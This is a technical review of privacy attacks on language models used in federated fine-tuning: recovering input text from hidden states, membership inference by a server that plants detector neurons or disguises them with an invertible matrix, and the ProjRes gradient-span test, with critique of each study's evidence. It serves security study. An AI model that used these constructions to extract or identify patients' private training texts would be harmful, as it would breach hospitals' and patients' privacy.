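*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* describes a slower attack on GPT-2 Small. It fails more often than SIPIT, so its results give a better idea of which tokens are hard to recover. Like SIPIT, it needs the model's weights and the vectors at every position, in this case from the last layer. At each position, it starts with a free vector in place of the unknown token's static embedding and adjusts it over hundreds of gradient steps until the model's output comes close to the leaked vector. It then tests the nearest real tokens one by one and accepts the first that fits, or takes the nearest if none fits.

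All the test inputs were ten tokens long, and a recovery counted as exact only if all ten were right.

| Text | Maximum gradient steps per token | Maximum candidates per token | Inputs | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 600 | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| Web pages | 600 | 100 | 100 | 35% |
| Web pages | 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% |
| Web pages | 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% |

The best result is partly due to brute force, since 10,000 candidates are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary. In most failures, the right token was just outside the candidate list.

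With 2,000 candidates, the attack got 542 tokens wrong, 417 of which begin a new word. The most frequent failures were "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their static embeddings lie close together, so a small error in the free vector leads to the wrong neighbour. Names, technical terms and digits have embeddings that are further apart, and the attack rarely missed them. If clinical text behaves the same way, an adversary would recover a drug and its dose more reliably than the function words around them, and a low exact-match rate would understate the harm.

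A wrong token disrupts recovery of the tokens after it, because the attack computes each later vector from the text recovered so far. The adversary can detect the error because the recomputed vectors no longer match the leaked ones. By the end of the text, the accumulated mismatch is about ten orders of magnitude larger than in a correct recovery, so the adversary can tell which reconstructions to trust without seeing the originals.

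The errors come from the search, not from information missing from the vectors. On the same 100 inputs, the released SIPIT code recovered every text at 0.65 seconds per token, while the slower attack at its most accurate setting recovered 96 per cent at 30.6 seconds per token. The study covers only one small model and very short English inputs, and it tests no defences. SIPIT's results on Llama and Mistral make model size less of a concern. These results matter most for split fine-tuning, which exposes a full set of vectors. Neither method carries over directly to BERT, because every vector there also depends on later tokens, so the search has no position to start from.

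### Why nearly parallel vectors can still be told apart

The theorem does not cover BERT, so evidence that its embeddings are distinct has to come from measurement. Deng and colleagues passed 50 randomly chosen sentences from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, through BERT-Base and compared their hidden embeddings. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was between 0.91 and 1 for all pairs, and only a vector compared with itself reached 1. Yet the L1 distances, which are the sums of the absolute differences between entries, were large.

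These findings are compatible because cosine similarity depends mostly on what the vectors have in common. If all the vectors share a large component, they all point roughly the same way, but subtracting one from another removes that component and leaves the differences. For two vectors of the same length $R$, the ordinary (Euclidean) distance is

$$\lVert u - v \rVert = R\sqrt{2(1-\cos(u,v))}$$

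When two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.91, the distance between them is 42 per cent of that length. Even at 0.99 it is 14 per cent, far more than rounding error in normal computation.

Deng and colleagues report that the part of a 768-entry vector that their membership attack, ProjRes, could not reconstruct had an L1 norm of about 100, or an average of 0.13 per entry. Two vectors can differ by this much and still have a cosine similarity of 0.99. For example, if every entry of one vector is 1 and the entries of the other alternate between 1.13 and 0.87, each pair of entries differs by 0.13, and the L1 distance is 768 × 0.13, or about 100.

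Deng and colleagues prefer L1 to the Euclidean distance because it accumulates many small differences. In the example above, the Euclidean distance is only 3.6. But an adversary needs a wide gap between the distance for a matching text and the distance for any other, and a larger number doesn't guarantee one. Rounding errors accumulate in the same way, and two vectors that differ under one measure also differ under the other. The 50 sentences give only 1,225 pairs from a single small model, so they support the claim that vectors are distinct in BERT but do not establish it for near-duplicate sentences.

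### Rounding and noise

The theorem guarantees only that the distance between two vectors is greater than zero. That distance could be $10^{-30}$, which is too small for ordinary computation to detect. The useful quantity is the margin $m$, the smallest distance between the vectors of any two texts in a given set. Von Strauss proves that the vectors stay distinct if each moves by less than $m/2$, and that larger movements can merge the closest pair.

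When vectors are stored at finite precision, some collisions must exist. A vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible texts of 3,900 tokens than there are such vectors, so some of those texts must have the same last-token vector. Nearly all possible texts of that length are gibberish, and this counting argument gives no reason to expect two real documents to collide.

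Von Strauss tested coarser rounding on texts drawn from a pool of 100,000 film reviews and web pages. Rounding to a grid with step $\delta$ moves each of the $d$ entries by at most $\delta/2$, so the vectors are certain to stay distinct if $\delta < m/\sqrt{d}$, which for Llama-3.1-8B is 1/64 of the margin $m$. Rounding the entries to 8 bits produced no collisions in any model. At 4 bits, which leaves about 16 possible values per entry, 1,713 pairs of texts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding used a single scale for each layer, set by the layer's largest entry, and a finer scheme would probably produce fewer collisions.

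Compressing the model's weights changes the model slightly but does not round the vectors it computes. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 4-bit weights, and the smallest distance between vectors in Llama-3.1-8B's final layer rose from 1.274 to 2.281. A hospital that compresses its frozen weights to save memory, as in Fed-MedLoRA, should not expect any privacy from it, although the adversary must use the same compressed weights to get an exact match.

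Similarly, SIPIT is certain to recover the text if the noise added at each position is shorter than half the distance between the two closest candidates for the next token. This is a worst-case limit, so noise that exceeds it does not necessarily protect the text. Suppose that two candidate texts have vectors 0.62 apart, and that the client adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of 4,096 entries. The noise vector is about 6.4 long, ten times the distance between the candidates. But only the noise along the line between the two candidate vectors can cause confusion, and its standard deviation is 0.1. An adversary who picks the nearer candidate will therefore be right 99.9 per cent of the time. The task is harder with a long list of candidates, so the same noise may hinder reconstruction much more than a choice between two known texts.

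### Near-duplicates and long inputs

The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were near-identical pieces of Python code, most of which differed only in the number of blank lines at the end. One such pair in Llama was still 1.274 apart in the final layer. Two texts are harder to tell apart from a token's vector when they differ only slightly and far from that token, such as two letters that give different doses on the first page, when the adversary sees only the last token's vector.

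The evidence on how one early edit affects the vectors in a long text is thin. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distances in GPT-2 Small grow with length at first and then level off, but they compared unrelated texts. Von Strauss divided the distance between two texts' last-token vectors by the number of tokens that differ, for texts of 16 to 512 tokens, and found that the lowest values fall as texts get longer. These pairs were also random, and two random texts differ at nearly every position, so the number of differing tokens grows with length and lowers the ratio by itself. Neither study isolates the effect of a single early edit.

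In extreme cases, the last token's vector no longer identifies its text. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero et al., 2024) proves that representational collapse can bring the last vectors of two texts so close that floating-point numbers no longer separate them, and measures the effect in Gemma 7B. The proof relies on repeated tokens at the end of the sequence, which are rare in letters and clinical notes. The collapse also concerns only the last vector. An adversary who sees every position can compare the vectors at the word that differs, where the static embeddings are different and no long stretch of shared text has yet diluted the difference.

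## Membership inference by a server that sets the weights

Suppose the server's operator has a patient's referral letter and wants to know whether a hospital trained on it. The operator chooses the weights the hospital receives for the trainable module, so they can build a detector for the letter into those weights and read the result from the hospital's gradient. Vu and colleagues designed two such attacks, which they call active membership inference. Both can work from a single token's vector, in which case they depend on the sentence signature.

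### The security game

Vu and colleagues measure success with a game between a client and a dishonest server:

1. The client draws a set of different texts from some source and uses them as its training data.
2. A coin toss decides the target. On heads, the target is one of the client's texts, picked at random. On tails, it is some other text from the same source.
3. The server sees the target but not the coin. It sets the weights of the trainable module, and also the architecture if the protocol allows this.
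4. The client computes the gradient on all its data at those weights and returns it.
5. The server guesses how the coin fell.

Let $b$ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let $b'$ be the guess. The server's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \Pr[b'=1 \mid b=1] + \Pr[b'=0 \mid b=0] - 1$$

The server's advantage is twice its probability of guessing correctly, minus 1. A server that guesses at random has an advantage of 0, one that is right 86 per cent of the time has 0.72, and one that is always right has 1.

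The rules favour the server. It receives one client's gradient separately, computed at weights it knows exactly, as in FedSGD without secure aggregation. Half of all targets are members, whereas an attacker with a pile of referral letters might find that the hospital trained on very few of them. The non-members are random texts, so the server rarely has to tell a training note from a near-copy. However, the server can alter only the trainable module, because the rest of the model is public and a client could check it against its own copy.

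### A neuron that only the target turns on

Both attacks rely on ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. When the sum is negative, a tiny change in the neuron's weights changes neither its output nor the model's error, so the gradient with respect to those weights is exactly zero. If only the target makes this sum positive, the gradient can be non-zero only when the target is in the batch, however many other texts the batch contains.

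Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, obtained such a neuron by training. They argue that a neuron in the first layer cannot in general separate one input from all others, because its boundary is flat. They therefore used a neuron in the second layer, whose boundary can bend, and trained it as a small classifier with the label 1 for the target and 0 for a sample of similar data. On three image datasets, with batches of 20 to 100, the attack was right nearly every time. Five neurons in the first layer were enough for a success rate of 100 per cent.

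This attack takes only one round, but the server needs data that resemble the client's and must train a new detector for every target. The server also has no guarantee that the neuron stays off for inputs outside its sample. Vu and colleagues avoid the training by setting the detector's weights directly.

### The attack on two fully connected layers

Let $T$ be the target vector, with $d$ entries. The server gives the first layer $2d$ neurons and sets their weights and biases to

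$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} I \\ -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -T \\ T \end{pmatrix}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For an input $x$, the first $d$ neurons compute the entries of $x - T$ and the other $d$ compute those of $T - x$, with ReLU replacing negative values by 0. For each entry, at most one of the two neurons is on, and it outputs the absolute difference. A single neuron in the second layer has a weight of −1 on all these outputs and a small positive bias $\tau$, so it computes

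$$z = \max\left(\tau - \lVert x - T \rVert_1,\; 0\right)$$

The neuron is on only if the L1 distance between the input and the target is below $\tau$.

The toy model with two entries per vector shows how this works. Its operator wants to know whether a client trained on "Ann owes Bob" and uses Bob's vector after one bidirectional layer, (−1, 0.33), as the target. The first layer of the detector then has four neurons. With $\tau = 0.1$, the two sentences give these results:

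| Client's sentence | Token | Token vector | L1 distance to target | Output $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann owes Bob | Ann | (1, 0.33) | 2 | 0 |
| Ann owes Bob | owes | (0, 1.33) | 2 | 0 |
| Ann owes Bob | Bob | (−1, 0.33) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Ann paid Bob | Ann | (1.33, 0.33) | 2.33 | 0 |
| Ann paid Bob | paid | (1.33, 1.33) | 3.33 | 0 |
| Ann paid Bob | Bob | (−0.67, 0.33) | 0.33 | 0 |

The gradient of the bias $\tau$ is the sum of one contribution from each token that turns the neuron on. If the client has only "Ann paid Bob", there are no contributions and the gradient is exactly 0. If the client also has "Ann owes Bob", the word "Bob" in that sentence contributes and the gradient is no longer 0. The server guesses "member" whenever the gradient is non-zero.

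The proof that the advantage is 1 uses the same two cases. If the target vector is absent, every input is further than $\tau$ from it and the gradient is zero. If it is present, the neuron is on for that input and the gradient is non-zero. The server is therefore always right, for any batch size. Setting up the attack takes a number of steps proportional to $d^2$, roughly the time needed to fill in the matrix.

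The proof assumes that the model's error depends on the neuron's output, which the server can ensure by setting the weights that lead out of the neuron. It also needs a suitable $\tau$. Vu and colleagues suggest that any value below the smallest distance between two entries in the model's dictionary works, and that the server can find one because the dictionary is public. That rule works for static embeddings but not for token vectors. In the toy model, the closest static embeddings are 1 apart, so $\tau = 0.9$ satisfies the rule. But Bob's vectors in the two sentences are only 0.33 apart, so the neuron would output 0.57 for "Ann paid Bob" and the server would wrongly conclude that the client had the other sentence.

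In their appendix, Vu and colleagues give a condition that does work: $\tau$ must be smaller than the distance from the target to every other vector in the data. The server cannot check this without the data, so they advise making $\tau$ very small. However, the client's computation must also reproduce the target with a total error, summed over all entries, of no more than $\tau$. If two machines' rounding differs by 0.0001 per entry, the total over 768 entries can reach 0.08. Dropout in the frozen layers would move the vector much further and keep the detector off even when the client has the text.

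Secure aggregation would give only partial protection. Hospitals without the letter contribute zero to the gradient of this bias, so the server learns from a non-zero total that at least one hospital has it. The server could even find out whether a particular hospital has the letter by sending the detector to that hospital alone.

### From a whole sentence to one token

The proof holds for any target vector, including one that joins all the token vectors of a text end to end. With 32 tokens and a width of 768, such a vector has 24,576 entries, and the first layer of the detector needs about 1.2 billion weights, compared with 110 million in all of BERT-Base. Models also rarely feed the joined vector into a fully connected layer, which usually processes each token's vector separately.

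In their Remark 1, Vu and colleagues therefore replace the whole text with the vector of one token, which reduces the first layer to about 1.2 million weights. They acknowledge that one might expect the attack to suffer because it uses much less of the input, but they answer that the vector is a sentence signature, meaning that it identifies the text. The proof doesn't cover this claim, since it shows only that the server can detect a vector. In a decoder, a token's vector identifies at most the text up to that token, so a detector for the tenth token responds to every letter that begins with the same ten tokens.

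The attack also requires a module with a ReLU after each of the detector's two layers. An adapter, as Vu and colleagues describe it, has one non-linear step between its two layers, and LoRA has none between $A$ and $B$. A server restricted to these designs therefore cannot use the attack as written, but if it can choose the architecture, it can add the layers it needs, for example as a classification head on top of the frozen model.

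The size of the first layer can also be an obstacle. For a model with a width of 4,096, such as Llama-3.1-8B, this layer needs 33.6 million weights for a single target, most of the 42 million that Fed-MedLoRA trains. Vu and colleagues note that the server can save space by checking only some entries of the target. A first layer with 64 neurons can check 32 entries, so the attack works only if those entries distinguish the target from every other vector.

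### The attack on self-attention

The second attack is for modules that begin with a self-attention layer. The server first sets up an attention head that returns each token's own vector. To do this, it makes the queries and keys nearly copies of the token vectors, multiplied by a factor that includes a constant $\beta$. Each query therefore matches its own key best, and with a large $\beta$, almost all the attention goes to the token itself. Vu and colleagues take this idea from work that treats attention as a Hopfield network, a kind of memory that returns the stored pattern closest to its input.

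The server then sets one head's query matrix to remove the part of each vector that points in the target's direction. Most other tokens' queries change little, so those tokens still attend mostly to themselves. The target's query becomes zero, which matches every key equally well. In a text of 32 tokens, each token therefore gets 1/32 of the target's attention, and the head returns the average of the whole text. A second head removes a random direction instead, so it still returns the target.

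The layer subtracts the second head's output from the first. The difference is close to zero at every ordinary token, but at the target it is the gap between the text's average and the target vector. A negative bias followed by ReLU sets small differences to zero, so the layer's output weights get a non-zero gradient only when the gap is large. Two more heads compute the same difference with the opposite sign, because ReLU would otherwise discard the negative entries.

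How well this works depends on what Vu and colleagues call the separation of patterns. A token's separation is the dot product of its vector with itself, minus its largest dot product with any other token's vector in the text. If the separation is small, the token's query matches another token almost as well as itself, and the head returns a mixture even when the target is absent. A larger $\beta$ partly compensates by sharpening the attention.

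Vu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the advantage that accounts for two kinds of error. The attack can raise a false alarm when another token points partly in the target's direction, because the first head then alters that token's query too. It can miss the target when the target lies close to the average of all tokens, because replacing the target with the average then changes little. Both errors become rare as the width grows, since random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to each other and far from their average, so the bound approaches 1.

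At the sizes used in the experiments, however, the bound guarantees nothing. For 32 token vectors of equal length, its conditions require the cosine similarity between the target and another token to be within about 0.003 of zero. Randomly directed vectors with 768 entries typically have a cosine similarity about 0.036 above or below zero, so most pairs fail. The bound also takes the probability that a pair passes and raises it to the power of twice the number of tokens in the batch. With 40 texts of 32 tokens, the exponent is 2,560, and even a pass rate of 99.9 per cent per pair would leave only an 8 per cent chance of avoiding false alarms. Real vectors are probably much further from meeting the similarity condition than random ones, as those that Deng and colleagues compared in BERT had cosine similarities of at least 0.91.

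The proof also assumes that tokens are independent, which conflicts with Remark 1. If attention ties the tokens of a sentence together strongly enough for one of them to identify the rest, they are not independent, and multiplying their probabilities is not justified. The true advantage could be higher or lower than the formula gives. *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models* (Nguyen, Vu et al., 2025) keeps the independence assumption when it extends the analysis to images. It simulates the bound for random vectors on a sphere, with 10,000 to 35,000 entries per vector and at most 15 vectors per input. BERT's vectors are much shorter, and its inputs can contain many more of them. The attack on fully connected layers does not need the independence assumption.

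*Decepticons* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier attack that also alters the attention weights, but for reconstruction. The server makes an early attention layer copy part of the first token's vector into reserved entries of every other token's vector in the same sequence, where it serves as a tag. After extracting individual token vectors from the gradient, the server uses the tags to group them by sequence and the position information to put them in order. The server creates this signature itself, whereas Vu and colleagues rely on the one that a normal model already produces.

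### Results without noise

Vu and colleagues tested the attacks on IMDB film reviews, Yelp reviews, Twitter messages and customers' messages about finance. They ran the texts through five language models and treated the resulting vectors as the client's data. Each batch had 40 texts of 32 tokens, and each token's vector had 768 dimensions. They placed the detector after an early, a middle and a late layer and played 40 games for each combination of dataset and layer, so every accuracy in the table is an average over 480 games. As a baseline, they adapted Nguyen and colleagues' trained neuron to text.

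| Attack | Weights needed | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | GPT-1 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, whole text | 1.2 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fully connected, one token | 1.2 million | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Self-attention, one token | 11.8 million | 96% | 100% | 88% | 100% | 86% |
| Trained neuron, whole text | 24.6 million | 94% | 78% | 87% | 100% | 78% |
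| Trained neuron, one token | 0.8 million | 94% | 77% | 86% | 100% | 77% |

The attack on fully connected layers made no mistakes, consistent with the proof. The self-attention attack did at least as well as the baseline on every model and much better on RoBERTa, even though its theoretical bound gives no guarantee at this size. In a separate test on IMDB reviews with BERT, the self-attention attack inferred membership correctly in batches of 500 when $\beta$ was large.

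An attack with 86 per cent accuracy can still be of little use for finding a rare match. Suppose that the self-attention attack on GPT-2 errs equally often on members and non-members, and that a server tests 1,000 letters, of which the hospital used one. The server would get about 140 false alarms and would probably detect the one real match. The attack on fully connected layers does not have this problem as long as no two texts produce the same vector at the chosen position.

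These experiments use short texts and small models from 2018 and 2019, but neither limit matters much for the fully connected attack, because its success follows from arithmetic. The attack depends on the texts giving distinct vectors and the client's computation being exact. Noise makes the computation inexact, and all the methods in the table lose accuracy when the client adds enough of it.

### Word or context

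Vu and colleagues say their experiments illustrate Remark 1, since the attack with one token's vector does as well as the attack with the whole text. But both attacks score 100 per cent, so the comparison cannot show whether one token's vector carries less information than the whole text. A more basic problem is that a token's vector also reflects which word it belongs to. If the target is the vector for "purulent" and no other text in the batch contains that word, the detector can succeed without using the context.

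Knowing the target token's position would help to settle this, but Vu and colleagues do not report it. BERT begins every input with the same marker. If the target was that marker's vector, only the context could have distinguished the texts, which would be strong evidence for the signature. In GPT-1 and GPT-2, the first token's vector contains no context. Many reviews begin with "I" or "This", so a detector for that position would often give false alarms, unless the experiment excluded targets that match a vector in the client's data. At any other position, the word and its context both contribute, and the results do not separate their effects.

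One test by Vu and colleagues suggests that the word alone may be enough to win the game. Besides BERT's vectors, they tried one-hot vectors on the IMDB reviews, and the self-attention attack was right every time, even with batches of 500. A one-hot vector is all zeros except for a single 1. If the position of the 1 stands for the vocabulary item, as it usually does, the vector contains no context. A perfect score then means that none of the words used as non-member targets occurred in the client's texts. An experiment with such targets tests whether the server can detect a vector, but not whether the vector identifies a sentence.

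A better control would hold the word fixed and vary the sentence. For example, every note in the hospital's batch could contain the word "discharge", and the target could be the vector for "discharge" from a note that may or may not be in the batch. A harder version would use notes that differ only in one dose. Vu and colleagues report no test of this kind.

The test by Nikolaou and colleagues with 10,000 openings and one shared ending came close to this. The smallest Euclidean distance they found in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 6.227, and the L1 distance is never smaller than the Euclidean distance. A detector with $\tau = 1$ would therefore have told all 10,000 texts apart by context alone, if the client's computation was accurate enough. This supports Remark 1 for decoders better than the membership experiments do, but there is no comparable test for BERT.

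### Whether clients would notice

A server that alters the weights leaves evidence on the client's machine, unlike one that only reads updates. The detector is easy to recognise in the form Vu and colleagues give it, because its first layer consists of an identity matrix and its negative, with the target vector and its negative as biases. A hospital that inspected these values would suspect an attack, and could read off the target vector and compare it with the vectors of its own notes.

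The server can easily disguise these weights. If it replaces the identity matrix with any invertible matrix $R$ and the target in the biases with $RT$, the neuron computes $\max(\tau - \lVert R(x-T)\rVert_1, 0)$. The distance is still zero only when $x = T$, so the detector works as before with a suitable $\tau$, but the weights can look random at a glance. A client who knows what to look for could still notice that the rows come in opposite pairs and solve for $T$.

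Nguyen, Lai and colleagues gave a similar reply for their trained neuron. They found that the distribution of its weights largely coincides with that of weights from an honest server, and concluded that a client cannot detect the attack by looking at the distribution. This test is narrow because a distribution shows how often each value occurs but not how the weights work together. A client might still detect the attack by checking what the neurons do.

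In one such check, the client computes the gradient separately for each text. The detector's bias gets its entire gradient from one of the 1,280 tokens in a batch of 40 texts, so the client can see that a single text accounts for all of it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023) examines checks of this kind for attacks that reconstruct images. It shows that clients could detect the earlier attacks by malicious servers, either from the weights or from gradients in which one example dominates.

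They then built an attack, SEER, to get around such checks. The server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder, and only the decoder separates one example from the rest, so the gradient that the client sees does not isolate an example. It is an open question whether a membership detector for text could use the same trick. The exact zero that makes the attack by Vu and colleagues so reliable also makes it visible, and a server that gives up the exact zero to avoid detection may lose the guarantee.

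A hospital has the best chance of catching an altered module in the first round. If the participants agree in advance on the module's starting values, for example by generating them from a shared random seed, each hospital can check that it received exactly those values. In later rounds, the correct weights depend on the other hospitals' updates, which a hospital normally does not see.

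## Membership inference from ordinary gradients

A server can also infer membership without altering any weights. The gradient an honest client returns depends in a simple way on the client's token vectors, so a server with a candidate text can use ordinary linear algebra to look for that text's vector.

### The gradient of a linear layer

The attack applies to any trainable layer that multiplies token vectors by a weight matrix. Adapters, LoRA modules, attention projections and classification heads contain such layers. Let $x_i$ be the layer's $d$-dimensional input vector at token $i$, and let $y_i = Wx_i + b$ be its output, with one entry for each of the $m$ output neurons. The index $i$ runs over all $N$ tokens in the batch, across all texts.

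The weight in row $j$ and column $k$ of $W$ affects the model's error only through output $j$, where it multiplies entry $k$ of the token vector. By the chain rule, each token therefore contributes the effect of output $j$ on the error, times entry $k$ of its vector. Let the error signal $\delta_i$ collect these effects for all $m$ outputs at token $i$. The gradient of the whole matrix is then

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i\, x_i^{\top}$$

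and its row $j$ is $\sum_i \delta_{i,j}\, x_i$, a weighted sum of the batch's token vectors. All the vectors that such weighted sums can produce make up the span of the token vectors, and every row of the gradient lies in it. Jiang and Shen (2026), in *FISGuard*, trace the leak to this sum and point out that it occurs in any layer that a client trains on private token vectors and whose gradient the server can see.

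For example, take a layer of width 3 and a client with two tokens, whose vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The layer has two output neurons, and the error signals are (2, 1) for the first token and (−1, 3) for the second. The rows of the gradient are

$$2\,(1,0,0) - (0,1,1) = (2,-1,-1), \qquad (1,0,0) + 3\,(0,1,1) = (1,3,3)$$

The two rows span the same plane as the two token vectors, although neither row is a token vector and the server doesn't know the error signals. For example, three times the first row plus the second is (7, 0, 0), which points in the same direction as the first token's vector.

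To test a candidate, the server subtracts the closest vector in this plane, called the projection, to get the residual. For the candidate (0, 0, 1), the projection is (0, 0.5, 0.5) and the residual is (0, −0.5, 0.5), which has an L1 size of 1. The server correctly concludes that the client did not use this vector. The candidate (1, 2, 2) was never an input either, but it leaves no residual because it equals the first token vector plus twice the second.

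### When the test works

False matches like (1, 2, 2) become rare when the width is much larger than the number of tokens. A vector with a random direction has zero probability of lying exactly in the span, and on average a share $1 - N/d$ of its squared length lies outside it. This share is a third in the example and 93 per cent for 300 tokens and a width of 4,096. Real token vectors are far from random. In BERT they all point in roughly the same direction, so much of a non-member's vector also lies in the span, and the test depends on the part that differs between texts.

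False matches come more often from shared opening words than from chance. In a decoder, a candidate that shares only its opening words with one of the client's texts has residuals of zero for those words.

For the test to be exact, the number of tokens must also satisfy two limits:

$$N \le \min(d-1,\; m)$$

The first limit keeps the token vectors from spanning the whole space. If the client in the example had a third token with the vector (0, 0, 1), the three vectors would span all three dimensions. With three output neurons, the gradient could span them too, in which case every candidate would leave a residual of zero.

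The second limit exists because $m$ rows can span at most $m$ dimensions. If the layer in the example had only its first neuron, the server would see only the row (2, −1, −1), and the results would change as follows:

| Candidate | Client's own vector | Residual, two neurons | Residual, one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | No | 1 | 1.33 |
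| (1, 2, 2) | No | 0 | 5 |

With one neuron, the client's own vectors also leave residuals, and the client's vector (0, 1, 1) leaves a larger residual than (0, 0, 1), which the client never used.

The error signals must also be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. *DAGER* (2024), which uses the same test to reconstruct text, makes this assumption and reports that it holds in practice. The assumption can fail for tokens that have no effect on the error. For example, a classifier may use only one token's vector from the last layer. A module after that layer's attention step then gets an error signal only from that token, so the other tokens do not contribute to its gradient.

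These limits are tight for long documents. A full query matrix in Llama-3.1-8B is 4,096 by 4,096, so the exact test works for at most 4,095 tokens, or five clinical notes of 800 tokens each. Under FedAvg, a client's update sums the gradients from all its local steps, so $N$ includes the tokens of every different text it used. A hospital that trains on 1,000 such notes before sending its update uses 800,000 tokens. *DAGER* recovered most of the text from FedAvg updates, but each client had only 16 short film reviews. Secure aggregation also increases $N$, because the server sees only a sum over the tokens of all participating hospitals.

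### ProjRes

In April 2026, Deng and colleagues built their membership attack ProjRes, short for projection residual, on this test. The server follows these steps:

1. It runs the candidate text through the model and records the vector that reaches the trainable module.
2. It takes the client's gradient for the module's first layer and finds the span of the weight gradient.
3. It projects the candidate's vector onto that span.
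4. It subtracts the projection and adds up the absolute values of the remaining entries.
5. It guesses "member" if the total is below a threshold, for which Deng and colleagues recommend 0.01.

The attack needs a gradient from only one round and no extra training. Testing a candidate took 0.4 seconds on BERT-Base and 2.1 seconds on GPT2-Large.

In the main experiment, 30 clients used FedSGD with batches of 16 texts. They trained an adapter after every transformer layer, and each adapter's first layer halved the width of the token vectors. The server attacked in round 50 and tested 100 members and 100 non-members for each model and dataset. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a random member looks more like a member than a random non-member does. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The average lengths are in words, although the paper labels them as characters,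 which is implausible for a film review.

| Dataset | Average length | BERT-Base | GPT2-Large | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (example sentences from linguistics) | 7.7 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Yelp (short tips about businesses) | 11.4 | 0.894 | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.933 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 19.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 233.8 | 0.807 | 0.819 | 0.731 | 0.867 |

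The best of seven earlier attacks scored between 0.54 and 0.75, depending on the model and dataset. Most of them rely on signals that fade as training progresses, such as a lower error on training texts. ProjRes uses the relation between gradients and token vectors, which holds at any weights, and it still scored 1.0 on CoLA with BERT-Base after 400 epochs. Varying the number of clients from 5 to 200 made no difference because the server examines one client's gradient at a time. These clients sent their gradients without added noise or pruning, both of which weaken the attack.

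The server can still choose a bad threshold when the AUC is perfect. On CoLA, thresholds from 0.0005 to 0.01 gave no errors, but a threshold of 0.05 misclassified 15 of the 100 non-members as members. Some non-members therefore leave almost no residual, even though Deng and colleagues give a typical reconstruction error of about 100. If a test on 100 non-members produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, or 30 false alarms in 1,000 letters.

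On Yelp, the threshold of 0.01 gave no false positives but missed 16 of the 100 members. Deng and colleagues attribute the misses to padding, the filler tokens that bring every text in a batch up to the length of the longest one. This explanation is doubtful because filler tokens get no error signal and add nothing to the gradient if the model ignores them as it should. The number of real words can't explain the difference either, because a batch of 16 SST sentences has more of them than a batch of 16 Yelp tips.

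### Batch size and module size

Deng and colleagues also varied the batch size and the trainable module, using Qwen2.5-14B and SST. The AUC was 1.000 for every module up to a batch size of 64, then fell:

| Module | Output neurons | Batch of 64 | 128 | 256 | 896 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward projection | 5,120 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.963 | 0.963 |
| Query projection | 5,120 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.943 | 0.953 |
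| Larger adapter | 4,267 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.972 | 0.946 | 0.744 |
| Smaller adapter | 2,560 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.947 | 0.696 | 0.637 |
| LoRA on the query projection | 2,560 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.949 | 0.958 |

The table leaves out four intermediate batch sizes. The published scores for 384 and 640 are identical in every row, as are those for 512 and "786", which suggests a copying error.

Deng and colleagues conclude that larger modules leak more. The two adapters fit this conclusion, but the LoRA module leaks about as much as a query projection with twice as many neurons. The clearest difference is that LoRA leaks more than the smaller adapter, although both have the same number of neurons. Deng and colleagues attribute this difference to the adapter's activation function. A neuron that stays off for the whole batch has a gradient of zero, so the server gets fewer useful gradient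 rows than the adapter's size suggests.

The AUC for large batches is surprisingly high, at 0.953 for 1,024 SST sentences on Qwen2.5-14B. A batch of that size has about 19,600 words, while the model's width is 5,120. If all those tokens contributed independent vectors, the gradient of the query projection would fill the whole space, every candidate would pass and the AUC would be 0.5.

One possible explanation is that most tokens contribute nothing to the gradient. Classifiers built on decoders usually read only the last token's vector, so in the last layer the gradient of the query projection contains one vector for each sentence, or 1,024 in all, which is well within the limit. But if that explained everything, a batch of 16 IMDB reviews would contribute only 16 vectors and the attack should be perfect, yet it scored between 0.731 and 0.867. The limits show when the exact test works, but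 neither way of counting tokens accounts for all the results.

### The vector that represents a text

The server must choose which of a text's vectors to test. Deng and colleagues say only that they used the sample's "hidden embedding", without specifying its position or whether they averaged several vectors. Their results rule out the first token for the decoders, because its vector contains no context and many sentences in CoLA start the same way. The last token would work. The average of all the text's token vectors would also work, because it is a weighted sum and so lies in the span.

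Most sentences in CoLA and SST end with a full stop, so if the attack used the last token, it usually compared vectors for the same token in different contexts, and the perfect scores would be strong evidence for the sentence signature. If it used an average, the words themselves could have separated the texts, as they could in the experiments by Vu and colleagues.

The two largest models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, were also incomplete, because hardware limits led Deng and colleagues to run only their first two transformer layers. The scores confirm that the attack works at widths of 4,096 and 5,120, but not that it works at full depth.

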